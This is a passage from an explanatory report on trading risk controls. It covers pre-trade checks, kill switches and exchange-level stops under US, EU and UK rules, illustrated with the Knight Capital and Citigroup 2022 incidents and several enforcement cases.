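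When Knight's staff removed the new code from the other seven servers, they made another material change to live systems. The RTS 6 rule on reviewing changes makes no exception for emergencies, although it lets the depth of the review vary with the size of the change. Even a short review might have prevented the removal if someone had asked which code the servers would run instead.

The annual duties address Knight's controls more than its faulty code. A stress test would probably not have revealed that Power Peg ignored filled orders, but it might well have exposed the weaknesses of PMON, the main monitoring screen. The value of a self-assessment depends on the questions reviewers ask, and Knight's reviewers asked too few under the Market Access Rule.

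The duty to set limits in advance is the one most likely to have reduced the loss, because limits do not depend on anyone finding the fault beforehand. A cautious cap on order count or position size could have stopped the router within seconds if it blocked orders automatically, which Knight's $2 million limit on the 33 Account did not do.

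## Checks on orders before they leave the firm

A pre-trade check is a small program that compares each order with a list of limits. If the order is inside every limit, the program passes it on to the venue. Some limits are hard blocks, and the program rejects any order that breaks one. Others are soft blocks, where the program holds the order and warns a trader, who can cancel it or send it anyway.

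### How a check treats an order

The simplest limits apply to one order at a time. A price collar stops an order whose price is too far from the market price. Value and volume limits stop an order for too much money or too many shares. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the release that adopted the Market Access Rule, gives the example of a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 and instead enters 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a value limit would not stop the mistake, but a price collar would.

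These limits do little against a program that keeps sending a reasonable order. In another of the SEC's examples, a faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. Each order is worth only $6,000, but if nobody notices for two minutes, the firm sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The table applies seven checks to that algorithm, using made-up limits and assuming a market price of $20.

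| Check | Example limit | Effect on the faulty orders |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Within 5% of the market price | All pass |
| Maximum value | $1 million per order | All pass |
| Maximum volume | 50,000 shares per order | All pass |
| Duplicate orders | 20 identical orders a second | Blocks the 21st order in each second |
| Message rate | 500 messages a second | Blocks the 501st message in each second |
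| Repeated executions | 1,000 runs of the strategy, then shutdown | Stops the algorithm after one second |
| Running credit or capital limit | $5 million in total | Blocks the 834th order and all later ones |

The duplicate and message limits in the table reset every second, so they slow the algorithm without stopping it. With only the message limit in place, the algorithm would still send $360 million of orders in two minutes. The last two checks cap the damage because they count from the start and do not reset by themselves.

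Duplicate orders are hard to define. A customer may have good reason to send ten identical orders in a row, and brokers told the SEC that a strict test would reject orders that were not duplicates. The SEC kept the requirement to block duplicates but let brokers choose their own test based on the type of customer and its past trading.

The message limit counts new orders, changes and cancellations, because all of them put a load on the venue's systems. The check on repeated executions, called a throttle in European rules, counts how many times a trading strategy has run.

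The running limit covers the firm's total exposure, meaning its position plus its open orders. Suppose a firm has a limit of $5 million, owns shares worth $3 million and has open orders to buy another $1.5 million. A new $1 million buy order would take the total to $5.5 million, so the check rejects it. A check that counted only the $3 million position would pass the order, and the firm would go over its limit if all its orders were filled.

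One commenter asked the SEC to let brokers count only executed orders. The SEC refused, because a firm can build up exposure through rapid orders before the executions show it. But it accepted that counting every order in full would greatly overstate the risk of strategies that cancel most of their orders. A broker may therefore discount open orders according to how likely they are to trade, as long as it keeps checking its estimate against how many do. The discount is probably least reliable during a malfunction. A market maker whose orders seldom trade may have a large discount, which would be far too large if a fault sent orders priced to trade immediately.

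A firm that trades on several venues also needs one total for its orders across all of them, because a separate check at each venue doesn't count orders sent elsewhere. The SEC allows a broker to divide a customer's limit among the venues instead. For example, a customer with a $1 million limit and access to five venues could have $200,000 at each. The broker cannot then move the unused part of one venue's share to another, so the customer may hit a limit while well below $1 million in total.

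### What the Market Access Rule requires

Before the Market Access Rule, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier without any checks, a practice the industry called "naked" access. The broker was legally responsible for these orders but might not know about them until they had traded. The rule ended the practice by requiring brokers to apply automatic checks before an order reaches a venue.

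The financial checks require brokers to block orders that would exceed a preset credit limit for each customer or a capital limit for the broker's own trading. Brokers must also block orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price, their size or signs of duplication, both one at a time and "over a short period of time". Checking orders over a short period matters for a fault like the one in the table, where every order looks normal on its own.

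The regulatory checks cover trading rules that a broker must comply with before sending an order, such as marking short sales, finding shares to borrow for them, and respecting trading halts. Brokers must also block customers from trading securities they are not allowed to trade, let only authorised people use the trading systems, and send reports of executions to their surveillance staff immediately.

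The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the checks. A hedge fund that trades through the broker cannot run them, and neither can another company in the broker's group. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which gives the views of the agency's staff, says that a broker may use software from an exchange or another independent supplier if only the broker can change the settings. The one exception to exclusive control is that a broker can, by written contract, hand some of the regulatory checks to a customer that is also a broker and knows the final investor better. The financial checks must stay with the broker that has market access.

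The staff also ruled out two shortcuts. Some systems sent a bad order to the exchange and immediately sent a cancellation after it, a method known as "chase and cancel". Others scrambled the order so the exchange could not process it. Neither meets the rule, because the order still reaches the exchange, where it might trade or cause technical trouble.

At least once a year, the broker must review whether its checks work and document the review. Its chief executive must certify that the checks comply with the rule and that the review took place. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes periodic testing of the checks as the basis for this certificate. Certifying makes the chief executive answerable, but Knight's case showed that the certificate's value depends on the quality of the review.

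The rule covers orders typed by hand, orders generated by software, and market makers' quotes. It does not specify how high any limit should be. According to the staff, a broker must use reasonable business judgment and be ready to show why it chose a figure and how that figure meaningfully limits its exposure. A broker may even raise a limit after an order has hit it, if the broker follows its procedures and records the reasons. This flexibility is hard to avoid, since a limit that suits a large bank would be useless for a small broker. But it also allows a broker to have every required check and still set the limits too high to stop anything.

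### European and futures rules

Article 15 of RTS 6 lists more specific checks: price collars, maximum order values, maximum order volumes, message limits and a throttle on repeated executions. It also requires firms to count every order towards the limits as soon as they send it. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The Market Access Rule does not name message limits or throttles, although the SEC's staff expect market makers to stop their systems from flooding the market with quotes by accident.

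RTS 6 is also stricter about overriding a block. A firm may do so only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Its risk management staff must verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it.

The European rule, Article 15, is narrower in that it applies only to firms that trade by algorithm or give clients electronic access to a venue. It does not cover a firm whose traders choose every detail of their orders by hand, while a US broker with market access needs the checks however its orders are produced. The UK kept Article 15 after leaving the EU.

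The Market Access Rule does not cover US futures, so the CFTC had to decide what to require for them. Its 2013 concept release led to a proposal called Regulation AT in late 2015, which would have required pre-trade limits at three levels: certain trading firms, the brokers that clear their trades, and the exchanges. It would also have let the CFTC and the Justice Department inspect firms' source code without a subpoena. Trading firms objected strongly to this, since their code contains their strategies. In 2016 the CFTC cut the three levels to two and narrowed its access to the code, but it never adopted the proposal.

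In June 2020 the CFTC withdrew Regulation AT, and in December it adopted three principles for futures exchanges instead. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, run all electronic orders through its own pre-trade checks, and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The principles added no duty for the trading firm whose program might fail, though a separate CFTC rule already required the brokers that clear futures trades to set risk limits and screen orders against them.

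### How checks fail

A limit can be so high that no plausible mistake reaches it. In September 2016 Merrill Lynch agreed to pay the SEC $12.5 million, slightly more than Knight had paid. The SEC found that mistaken orders sent through the firm had disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, Merrill had set its limit at 5 million shares per order, so an order for 60 times the daily volume would have passed this check.

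A check can also work as designed but fail to stop an order because staff raised the limit too readily. Morgan Stanley paid $4 million in December 2014 after a rogue trader at a customer firm bought a very large amount of Apple stock. The SEC found that Morgan Stanley's trading desk had raised the customer's credit limit without properly examining whether the increase was justified.

The third case was the most similar to Knight's. On 20 August 2013, a configuration error at Goldman Sachs turned internal order information into live options orders, all priced at $1. The firm sent about 16,000 of these orders to exchanges and traded about 1.5 million contracts within minutes of the opening. For many of these options, $1 was far from the market price, so a price collar on outgoing orders should have caught them. Goldman paid a $7 million penalty in June 2015.

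The position of a check matters as much as its limit. Knight's checks came too early to catch its router's faulty orders, and an order can also change after passing a check. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* reports that the exchange Nasdaq Texas found poor controls at TD Securities and at Cowen, a broker that merged into it, from November 2021 to April 2026. One control, based on average daily volume, had a limit too high to be effective.

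FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*, which appears to describe the same case, adds that the predecessor firm did not apply its price check to orders that clients had amended electronically. A client could have entered an order at a normal price and then changed it to an abnormal one. For shares above $50, the firm allowed prices up to 5% from the market, while the exchange's guideline for clearly erroneous trades was 3%, so an order could pass the firm's check and still lead to a trade that the exchange would consider cancelling.

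The firm also had no system for reviewing how often its traders overrode soft blocks. This weakness is common, because traders soon start to click without thinking through a warning they see many times a day. At Citigroup in London, one trader's click through such a warning had serious consequences.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, Citigroup's London business received a client's request to sell futures on the MSCI World index. One of its traders wanted to offset part of the resulting risk by selling $58 million of European shares. The best accounts of what followed are the 2024 *Final Notices* from the FCA, which regulates conduct in UK financial markets, and the PRA, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms.

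A tool for building such baskets was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the order system. The screen had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Since one unit was worth about $7,700, the system created orders to sell 349 stocks worth $444 billion in total.

The trader checked the value before going on, but in a field that depended on an outside data feed. The feed was down, so the system used a price of minus 1 and showed a value of minus 58 million, which looked right for a sale of $58 million. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

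At 8:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings. Only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader could override all the soft ones with one click, without reading the rest. The order had triggered the system's soft limit of $100 million for a whole basket, but because market data was missing, the warning showed only that the system could not find the basket's value. The trader overrode the soft warnings. A safer design would have refused the basket when it could not calculate the value.

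The trader could not override the hard blocks, which applied to each stock separately, with a limit of $2 billion or 200 million shares. They stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion, leaving 291 orders worth about $196 billion. A final window showed that total, and the trader clicked "OK".

The next table follows the basket through the firm's systems.

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader created | 349 | $444 billion |
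| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused by the trading algorithm's system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Entered the algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after starting to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | | $1.4 billion |

The algorithm was meant to spread the sales over the rest of the day by sending small child orders to the exchanges. Four checks inside its system suspended most of the parent orders as they traded. One of these suspended eight orders because the stock's price had moved 15% since the order arrived. Staff had raised that limit from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

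Nobody monitoring the trades stopped them. The team that normally watched this kind of order was short-staffed and on leave, and a desk that usually dealt with outside clients was covering for it. The covering desk did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. While European shares were falling, it was calling other trading desks and reading the news to find out why. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31, after the selling was over.

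The trader found the mistake through a risk screen, which at 9:07 showed a rapidly growing short position of $800 million instead of a long one of about $1.1 billion. The trader went back to the order system and, after several attempts, cancelled everything at 9:10:30, almost 14 minutes after the first orders had reached the algorithm. Within five minutes of the start of the selling, an index of European shares outside the UK had fallen to just over 4% below its previous close. The FCA wrote that the selling "coincided" with the fall, but did not say that it caused all of it. Citigroup lost $48 million.

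The checks reduced the order by more than 90%, but the algorithm could still have sold $24.6 billion if the trader had not looked at the risk screen. Its slow pace probably mattered as much as the remaining checks, because it gave the trader time to notice. A program designed to sell as fast as possible could have done far more damage in the same 14 minutes.

Both regulators thought a hard limit on the total value of a basket was the most important missing check. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced one in May 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. It would have cancelled the whole order, but the firm had never installed it in London. Citigroup had also exempted this type of order from a hard block on orders above 95% of a stock's daily volume, although it applied the block to orders sent to venues by another route. According to the FCA, that block would also have stopped every order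 in the basket.

Within two weeks Citigroup added both checks in London. It cut the limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price-move limit to 5%. It set the new limit for a whole basket at $4 billion, as in New York. That is nearly 70 times the size of the intended trade, so a smaller typing error could still pass this limit, and the other checks would have to stop it.

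The PRA also criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately and not following an order through all of them. An end-to-end test might have exposed the gaps between the systems' checks. The regulator had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls since 2018, and there had been earlier incidents.

In one of these, in May 2018, rejected orders contributed to a loss. A client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares of one company from another bank to Citigroup, which was to enter matching buy and sell orders at the closing price. The exchange rejected both because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first part with no price limit. They did not see that the sale had also failed until after the closing auction. The purchase of 2 million shares drove up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup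 lost $2.7 million. When a check stops only one order of a pair, or staff release only one, the firm is left with an unintended position.

Citigroup settled both cases in May 2024. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the PRA £33,880,000, each after a 30% discount for settling early. The fines came to £61.6 million, more than the firm had lost in the market.

### The EU's review and what ESMA now expects

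The May 2022 crash also led EU regulators to ask whether other firms had the same weaknesses. In January 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2024) announced a joint review with national regulators, using questionnaires sent to a sample of firms that trade by algorithm. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reported in July 2025 that most firms had built the checks into their trading, but that practices were "often divergent and not always robust".

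The Finnish Financial Supervisory Authority's *Thematic assessment on pre-trade controls implemented by investment service providers* (2025) found that Finnish firms generally had the required checks. At some firms, however, compliance staff had no apparent role in the checks, and at one firm neither did the risk managers. Traders were left to handle both the checks and the alerts. The review relied on the firms' own answers, so it is better evidence that the checks exist than that they would stop a mistake.

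ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, published on 26 February 2026, sets out what regulators should look for. It is not binding, and national regulators do not have to explain why if they choose not to follow it. However, a firm that departs from it can expect questions, because it interprets RTS 6, which is binding. The briefing does not apply in the UK.

ESMA expects firms to run all five named checks on every instrument they trade by algorithm. A firm that leaves one out must justify this in its annual self-assessment. The checks must cover every order, however small, and firms should not rely only on the trading venue's checks. A firm that buys its trading software is still responsible for setting and testing the limits.

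Several of ESMA's expectations relate to the weaknesses at Citigroup. ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends soft blocks with lower limits, so that traders receive a warning first. A block that a trader or the trading desk can override does not count as hard, and traders must not get round a hard block by splitting an order into smaller pieces. For soft blocks, ESMA recommends that the trader has to take an active step to continue, such as retyping the order details. Several soft blocks at once should also alert the monitoring staff. The trader in London would have been much more likely to notice the error if the system had required the quantity to be entered again.

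ESMA also wants traders, risk managers and compliance staff to set the limits together. Someone independent of the trading desk must monitor the alerts, and the head of the desk does not count as independent. ESMA gives no figures for the limits, which depend on each firm's business, but firms must base them on data and record their reasoning. Firms must test the checks before using them, after a major change and after any incident that suggests the checks are not working. They should also revise the limits periodically and record how often each check is triggered.

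These records are useful, but they don't show why a check has never blocked an order. The firm may make few mistakes, or its limit may be far too high, like Merrill's 5 million shares. To find out which, a firm could compare its limits with its largest genuine orders or send deliberately wrong orders through a test system.

Some firms now use machine learning to generate the signals their trading programs act on, often without human intervention. ESMA expects these firms to account for the risks of such signals when they design their checks. The limits can remain simple, because a maximum order value works the same way whether a person, a fixed formula or a learned model chose the order.

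The briefing is most specific about the kind of fault that ruined Knight. ESMA says that firms must apply limits to the parent order as well as to its child orders. When an algorithm sends the child orders, firms must also check that the running total of those orders does not exceed the size of the parent, to catch what ESMA calls "possible loops".

This check needs to get its running total by counting orders as they leave or from the firm's separate record of what has traded, which Knight had but did not connect to its router. If the check relies on the router's own count, a broken counter will make both the router and the check fail.

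## The firm's own kill switch

When a faulty program's orders stay within a firm's pre-trade limits, the firm has to stop the program with its kill switch. At some firms this is one button, and at others it is a written procedure that several people carry out on several systems. Some kill switches only cancel open orders, and others only block new ones. Cancelling open orders would not have been enough at Knight, because its faulty router kept sending new orders.

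### The steps of a stop

Suppose a firm runs 20 trading algorithms and one of them starts buying the same stock over and over. Someone at the firm or a monitoring program first has to notice the growing position, the unusual number of orders or a sudden loss.

The firm then has to decide whether the trading is faulty and how much of it to stop. Staff can stop one algorithm and leave the other 19 running only if they know which one is responsible, and Knight's staff could not quickly tell. A firm in that situation can either keep looking while its losses mount or stop all its trading.

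A firm's kill switch should block new orders before it cancels old ones, because otherwise the faulty algorithm can immediately replace the cancelled orders. The block works best outside the algorithm, for example on the last server that orders pass through before reaching the trading venues, because a faulty program may not respond to an instruction to stop.

Next, the firm asks each venue to cancel its open orders, but an order can still trade before the request arrives. If the firm has 500 open orders to buy 200 shares each at $20, and 50 of them trade before the requests arrive, it buys another 10,000 shares for $200,000.

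The venues report each order as cancelled or already traded. The firm has to compare these replies with its own list and treat any order without a reply as live. Unplugging the trading system stops new orders, but it leaves the old ones open at the venues and cuts off the firm's usual means of cancelling them. Some venues therefore offer cancel-on-disconnect, which cancels a firm's open orders when its connection drops. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry's trade association, FIA, includes it among the pre-trade controls.

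The firm still has the position. To reduce it, staff must be able to trade while the block is on, perhaps through a separate system with low limits or through another broker.

NYSE first called Knight at 9:35, according to the Wall Street Journal. Cancelling Knight's open orders once at that point would have removed only the orders then waiting, but blocking new orders would have ended the failure after five minutes instead of 45. Assuming the position grew at an even pace, it would have reached about $740 million instead of $6.65 billion, and the loss would have been about $50 million. Both figures might have been lower, because NYSE's unusual volume peaked much later.

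### The European requirement

Article 12 of RTS 6, the European Commission's rules for firms that trade by algorithm, requires a firm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all of its open orders immediately in an emergency, at any or all of the venues it uses. This covers orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order it has sent. Without that information, it could not cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest in place.

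Read literally, Article 12 covers only the cancelling of open orders, which would have done little for Knight. Other parts of RTS 6 deal with new orders. A broker that gives clients electronic access to venues must be able to stop the flow of a client's orders. Every firm must have a business continuity plan that covers:

- when to use the kill functionality
- how to shut down an algorithm or a whole trading system
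- how to manage the orders and positions that remain

The shutdown must not create disorderly trading. The plan must allow for missing staff as well as broken systems, and the firm must test it every year. The annual stress test also covers the kill functionality. This matters because a runaway program can create the traffic that the cancellations have to get through.

Latham & Watkins' *FCA Sets Expectations on Algorithmic Trading* (2018) lists kill functionality among the duties that raised many questions as firms prepared for RTS 6. One question was whether a single button had to cancel every order in every asset class, for both the firm and its clients. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) answered that firms could combine switches with procedures and did not need to connect all their systems through one piece of software. But a single decision by the firm had to be enough to withdraw all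 its orders, or any subset of them, immediately.

A firm with five trading systems could therefore comply if one person gave the order and five operators acted on it at once. An arrangement that required all five heads of desk to agree would be hard to defend. Even the first arrangement is slower than pressing a single button, and ESMA did not say how many seconds count as immediate.

In the UK, which kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU, the PRA (2018) describes a broader kill switch for the firms it supervises. It expects manual and automated controls that stop trading or shut users out, and a person must intervene before trading restarts. Each firm must decide in advance what will happen to orders already placed. These expectations cover all of a firm's algorithmic trading, including currency trading that other rules leave out. Hong Kong's monetary authority also expects "kill functionality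 to suspend trading", according to KPMG (2020).

### Alerts and matching records

A kill switch works only when someone or something uses it, so RTS 6 requires firms to monitor their algorithmic trading in real time whenever they are sending orders. The trader in charge of an algorithm and a risk control team that does not report to the trader must both monitor it. The monitoring system must produce an alert within five seconds of the event that caused it. The firm must then act as soon as possible, if necessary by withdrawing from the market in an orderly way.

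Five seconds is quick for a person, but a faulty order router can build a large position in that time. Knight's position grew by an average of about $12 million every five seconds. The deadline also applies only to the alert, not to the response. At Citigroup in 2022, the covering desk did not act on 284 alerts.

RTS 6 is meant to ensure that alerts and warnings reach someone with the power to act. Compliance staff must have direct access to the kill functionality or be able at all times to contact someone who does. Regulators, venues and clearing houses must also be able to reach the monitoring staff at any time. The firm must periodically test its contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours. NYSE called Knight several times on the morning of the failure, but such calls help only if the person who answers can stop the trading or quickly find someone who can.

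Firms must also compare their trading logs with records from venues, brokers and clearing houses (reconciliation), and must do so in real time where the other party supplies its records in real time. If a firm's system shows that it has bought 1,000 shares but the exchange's record shows 25,000, the gap reveals a fault even when every screen inside the firm looks normal, because the exchange's record does not pass through the faulty program. After a stop, the same comparison shows whether any orders are still live. FIA also recommends reconciliation, using drop copies, according to the trade publication PostTrade 360.

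The protection is weaker when a venue sends its records late. The firm must still reconcile them as soon as practicable, but a fast program may have done most of its damage by then.

### Automatic and human triggers

An automatic trigger blocks orders as soon as a measure, such as the firm's position or its losses, passes a limit. It can act in a fraction of a second and doesn't need anyone at a desk. But it can also fire when nothing is wrong, for example when one bad price in a data feed makes a healthy strategy appear to have lost millions.

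Stopping trading by mistake can be costly if it catches a firm halfway through a hedge, a trade meant to offset the risk of another. Suppose a firm buys $50 million of shares and starts selling $50 million of index futures to limit its losses if the whole market falls. The kill switch fires when it has sold only $20 million of the futures. That leaves $30 million of the shares unhedged, and if the market falls 2% before the firm can trade again, it loses $600,000.

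The PRA expects risk managers to plan for controls that malfunction, whether they stop trading by mistake or let it continue uncontrolled. The risks it lists are exposure above the firm's limits and failure to meet contractual or other obligations. Market makers are especially vulnerable to the second because they commit to keep quoting prices.

Even with wrong stops, an automatic trigger is probably worthwhile at a firm that trades very fast. Stopping Knight's router after five minutes would still have cost the firm about $50 million, and an automatic block within seconds would have saved nearly all of that. On those figures, the savings from one real failure would have paid for about 80 wrong stops like the one above. A firm gains less from an automatic trigger when it trades slowly, as Citigroup's algorithm did, because its staff have more time to step in.

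A person deciding whether to stop trading can consider things that a preset limit cannot, such as a known problem with a data feed or a half-finished hedge. But a manual halt depends on who has the authority to stop trading and whether they will use it. The person who first sees the fault may be junior and may hesitate, because stopping a profitable desk for no reason is embarrassing. A firm can make the decision easier by agreeing on the grounds for stopping in advance. The PRA expects firms to assign ownership of their kill switches and to write down what to consider when deciding whether to stop or restart.

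Firms also need practice in using their kill switches. At Citigroup, the trader needed several attempts and more than three minutes to cancel the orders after seeing the wrong position. The PRA expects firms to check periodically that their kill switches work and how quickly they take effect. Because kill switches are rarely needed, a broken one could go unnoticed for years, as Knight's Power Peg fault did.

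Most firms will want both kinds. The FCA's *Algorithmic Trading Compliance in Wholesale Markets* (2018) praised firms that sent alerts at set points such as 50% and 80% of a limit, which gives staff a chance to step in before an automatic block at 100%. Once the block is on, people can cancel the open orders and deal with the position. The PRA seems right to insist that only a person can restart trading, because restarting a program that is still faulty could cost far more than leaving a healthy one off for another ten minutes.

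### What US rules imply

The US has no rule worded like Article 12. The Market Access Rule's credit and capital limits work much like a kill switch for new orders, with the trigger fixed in advance, but the rule does not expressly require a broker to be able to cancel all its open orders at once.

The limits narrow this gap by counting open orders as well as completed trades. A broker that stops on reaching a $5 million limit should stay within it even if every open order then trades, unless it discounted those orders too heavily when counting them toward the limit.

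The rule also requires supervisory procedures, and the SEC objected that Knight lacked guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. A broker with no quick way to halt its own router would therefore struggle to show that its controls were adequate. But it could still argue that they were reasonable, whereas a European firm must be able to cancel its orders immediately.

| | RTS 6 | PRA | Market Access Rule |
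|---|---|---|---|
| Open orders | Firm must be able to cancel any or all immediately | Firm must decide in advance what happens to them | No express duty to cancel them |
| New orders | Automatic blocks at set limits, and arrangements to shut down an algorithm or system | Manual and automated controls that stop trading | Automatic blocks at credit and capital limits |
| Restart | A designated person, after a limit on repeated executions has switched the system off | Always needs a person, with authority set out in advance | No express duty |
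| Position left behind | Firm must have arrangements to manage it | Firm must plan for exposure above its limits if a control malfunctions | No express duty |

The CFTC, which regulates US futures markets, asked for views on kill switches in its 2013 concept release. FIA drew on nearly 100 people from its member firms to reply (Flanagan, 2013). The CFTC never adopted the proposal that followed. FIA lists kill switches among the controls that traders, brokers or exchanges should have, but its advice is voluntary.

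### What supervisors have found

Supervisors have published much more about what kill switches should do than about how well they work. In its 2018 review, the FCA cited as good practice an inventory listing all the risk controls on each algorithm, including its kill functionality. Some firms could give only general descriptions of their algorithms. Such a firm might be able to cancel everything but would find it harder to stop only the faulty program.

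The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (21 August 2025) covered ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. The FCA read each firm's latest yearly self-assessment under RTS 6, its validation report and supporting documents, then followed up on particular points with data requests and meetings. It found that the self-assessments had improved since 2018 and that all ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran these controls on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. The same server is also a good place to block new orders in an emergency.

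The FCA did not mention kill switches in the review. It may have found nothing to criticise or may not have looked closely. Its method was better at showing whether a firm had the right documents than whether staff could stop a runaway program in ten seconds.

However, some of its criticisms apply to a kill switch that a person triggers. Some firms had not clearly defined or documented who owned the pre-trade and post-trade controls, and some inventories did not name the people approved to operate an algorithm. Some compliance staff understood the controls poorly, and some firms left parts of RTS 6 out of their self-assessments. At a firm with several of these faults, staff could lose minutes working out whom to call.

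The FCA gave every firm individual feedback and asked for attestations where it thought them necessary. These are formal statements from firms, used here to make sure that they make the required improvements. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA's reply to an information request, shows that it used attestations with two firms. By then the FCA had made no further data requests since the review, though it had promised to keep assessing these controls in its ongoing supervision.

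### Trading algorithms that use AI

ESMA's February 2026 briefing on algorithmic trading notes that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 deals specifically with artificial intelligence. The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on a list of high-risk uses, which the EU reviews every year and which does not currently include trading. For now, a firm whose trading algorithm uses AI mostly has to follow the rules that apply to any other algorithm.

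ESMA mentioned the kill functionality as one possible response to a real-time alert, along with cancelling orders or withdrawing from the market, but did not propose a special kill switch for AI. It also advised firms to consider retesting an algorithm after they change the logic of its kill switch or retrain a machine learning component. Firms should also watch for small adjustments that add up to a large untested change.

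A kill switch, like an order limit, works the same way however an algorithm chose its orders, but deciding to use it may be harder with a learned model. If a fixed formula buys ten times its usual amount, a programmer can usually find out why by reading the code, whereas staff may be unable to tell whether a learned model that does the same is faulty or making an unusual but sensible response to the market. That is a reason to rely more on automatic limits on orders, positions and losses, which take effect without anyone having to judge the cause.

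ESMA expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, since RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have a general understanding of how the algorithms work. The law firm CMS remarks in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that many AI tools may not be explainable in this way. If so, the difficulty will be greatest after a stop, because staff can cancel orders without understanding the model but need to understand it to judge whether it is safe to turn back on.

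Many firms buy their algorithms from other companies. ESMA expects a firm that outsources its algorithmic trading to be able to suspend or end it without the supplier's consent or help. A firm that rents an AI model probably cannot shut down the model, which may serve many other customers, so it needs to keep control of the step that turns the model's outputs into orders.

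## Exchange and clearing-house stops on a single firm

If a firm fails to stop its own faulty program, an exchange can cut the firm off while everyone else keeps trading. The exchange can single out the firm's orders because every order carries a code identifying the firm that sent it and arrives through one of that firm's connections, called ports. If the firm was a large market maker, buyers and sellers may get worse prices for a while.

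An exchange can easily close a member's port, but it is harder to settle when it should cut the member off and who should decide. NYSE noticed Knight's abnormal trading within minutes on 1 August 2012 and telephoned the firm, but the faulty orders continued for about another 40 minutes. Eight weeks later the Industry Working Group proposed a numerical limit that would trigger the stop.

### Peak net notional exposure

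The group called its measure peak net notional exposure, where "notional" means the dollar value of the shares. For each stock, the exchange subtracts what the firm has sold from what it has bought. It then adds up these net positions across all stocks, counting short positions as positive amounts.

The group gave the example of a firm that buys 100 shares of XYZ at $10 and sells 40 of them, which leaves it $600 long. The firm also sells 100 shares of ABC short at $5 and buys back 20, which leaves it $400 short. Its exposure is $600 + $400 = $1,000.

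This firm has traded $2,000 worth of shares, twice its exposure. The gap is far wider for a market maker, which may buy and sell the same stock all day and finish with almost none of it. A limit on total trading could cut off a healthy market maker on a busy day, while a limit on exposure probably would not. The group added the short position to the long one because the two do not cancel out. Subtracting it would give an exposure of only $200, but the firm would lose money on both positions if XYZ fell and ABC rose.

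The measure misses a faulty program that keeps buying and selling the same stock in equal amounts. Suppose the program buys 100 shares at $10.01, sells them at $10.00 and repeats this a million times. It loses $1 million, but its exposure never rises above about $1,000. A limit on trading volume would catch this fault, and the group listed volume triggers among the ideas that needed more discussion.

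The group proposed this procedure:

1. The firm sets a limit together with the exchange, for one connection or for several combined.
2. The exchange tracks the firm's exposure from the opening of the market and can adjust the limit on busy days to avoid false alarms.
3. When the exposure reaches a set percentage of the limit, the exchange's system alerts the firm.
4. The firm finds out why and can raise the limit if the trading is genuine.
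5. If the firm breaks the limit, the exchange shuts down its trading session.
6. Trading restarts only after an authorised person at the firm confirms by voice that it should, and the exchange accepts this.

The limits would have been mandatory for every broker that belonged to an exchange. Requiring a spoken confirmation prevents a faulty program from switching itself back on.

The time available for the review in step 4 depends on how fast the fault uses up the limit. Suppose the limit is $100 million and the alert comes at 50%. A fault that adds $10 million a minute leaves staff five minutes, but one that adds $150 million a minute, roughly Knight's average, leaves them 20 seconds. Under that pressure, staff might raise the limit without a proper review, as Morgan Stanley's trading desk did even without such an emergency.

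The exposure figure counts only completed trades, and the group did not specify whether the shutdown would cancel the firm's open orders.

### The roundtable of 2 October 2012

Four days after the letter, kill switches took up much of the SEC's *Roundtable on Technology and Trading* (2012), a meeting of commissioners, exchanges and trading firms in Washington. Almost everyone supported them, but participants disagreed on how to build them, according to SIFMA's *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, a summary by the US securities industry's trade association.

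They disagreed most about whether a switch should work automatically. Lou Steinberg, chief technology officer at the broker TD Ameritrade, thought an exchange or market maker that noticed unusual trading should sometimes talk to the firm first. He warned that shutting his firm off automatically could destabilise the market, according to BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren’t a “big red easy button”* (2012). He also argued that automatic switches could do more harm than manual ones because they are software and can malfunction (The Regulatory Review's *Discussion of Securities Market “Kill Switch” Dominates SEC Roundtable* (2012)).

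In a letter to the SEC the day before, TD Ameritrade (2012) had gone further, saying that it did not think a switch that cut all its connections justified the cost. The company could already cut its own connections, and it feared that using such a switch would leave it unable to recover within a reasonable time. It expected that the switch might limit the immediate loss but would probably do far more damage to its reputation, so staff would be reluctant to use it.

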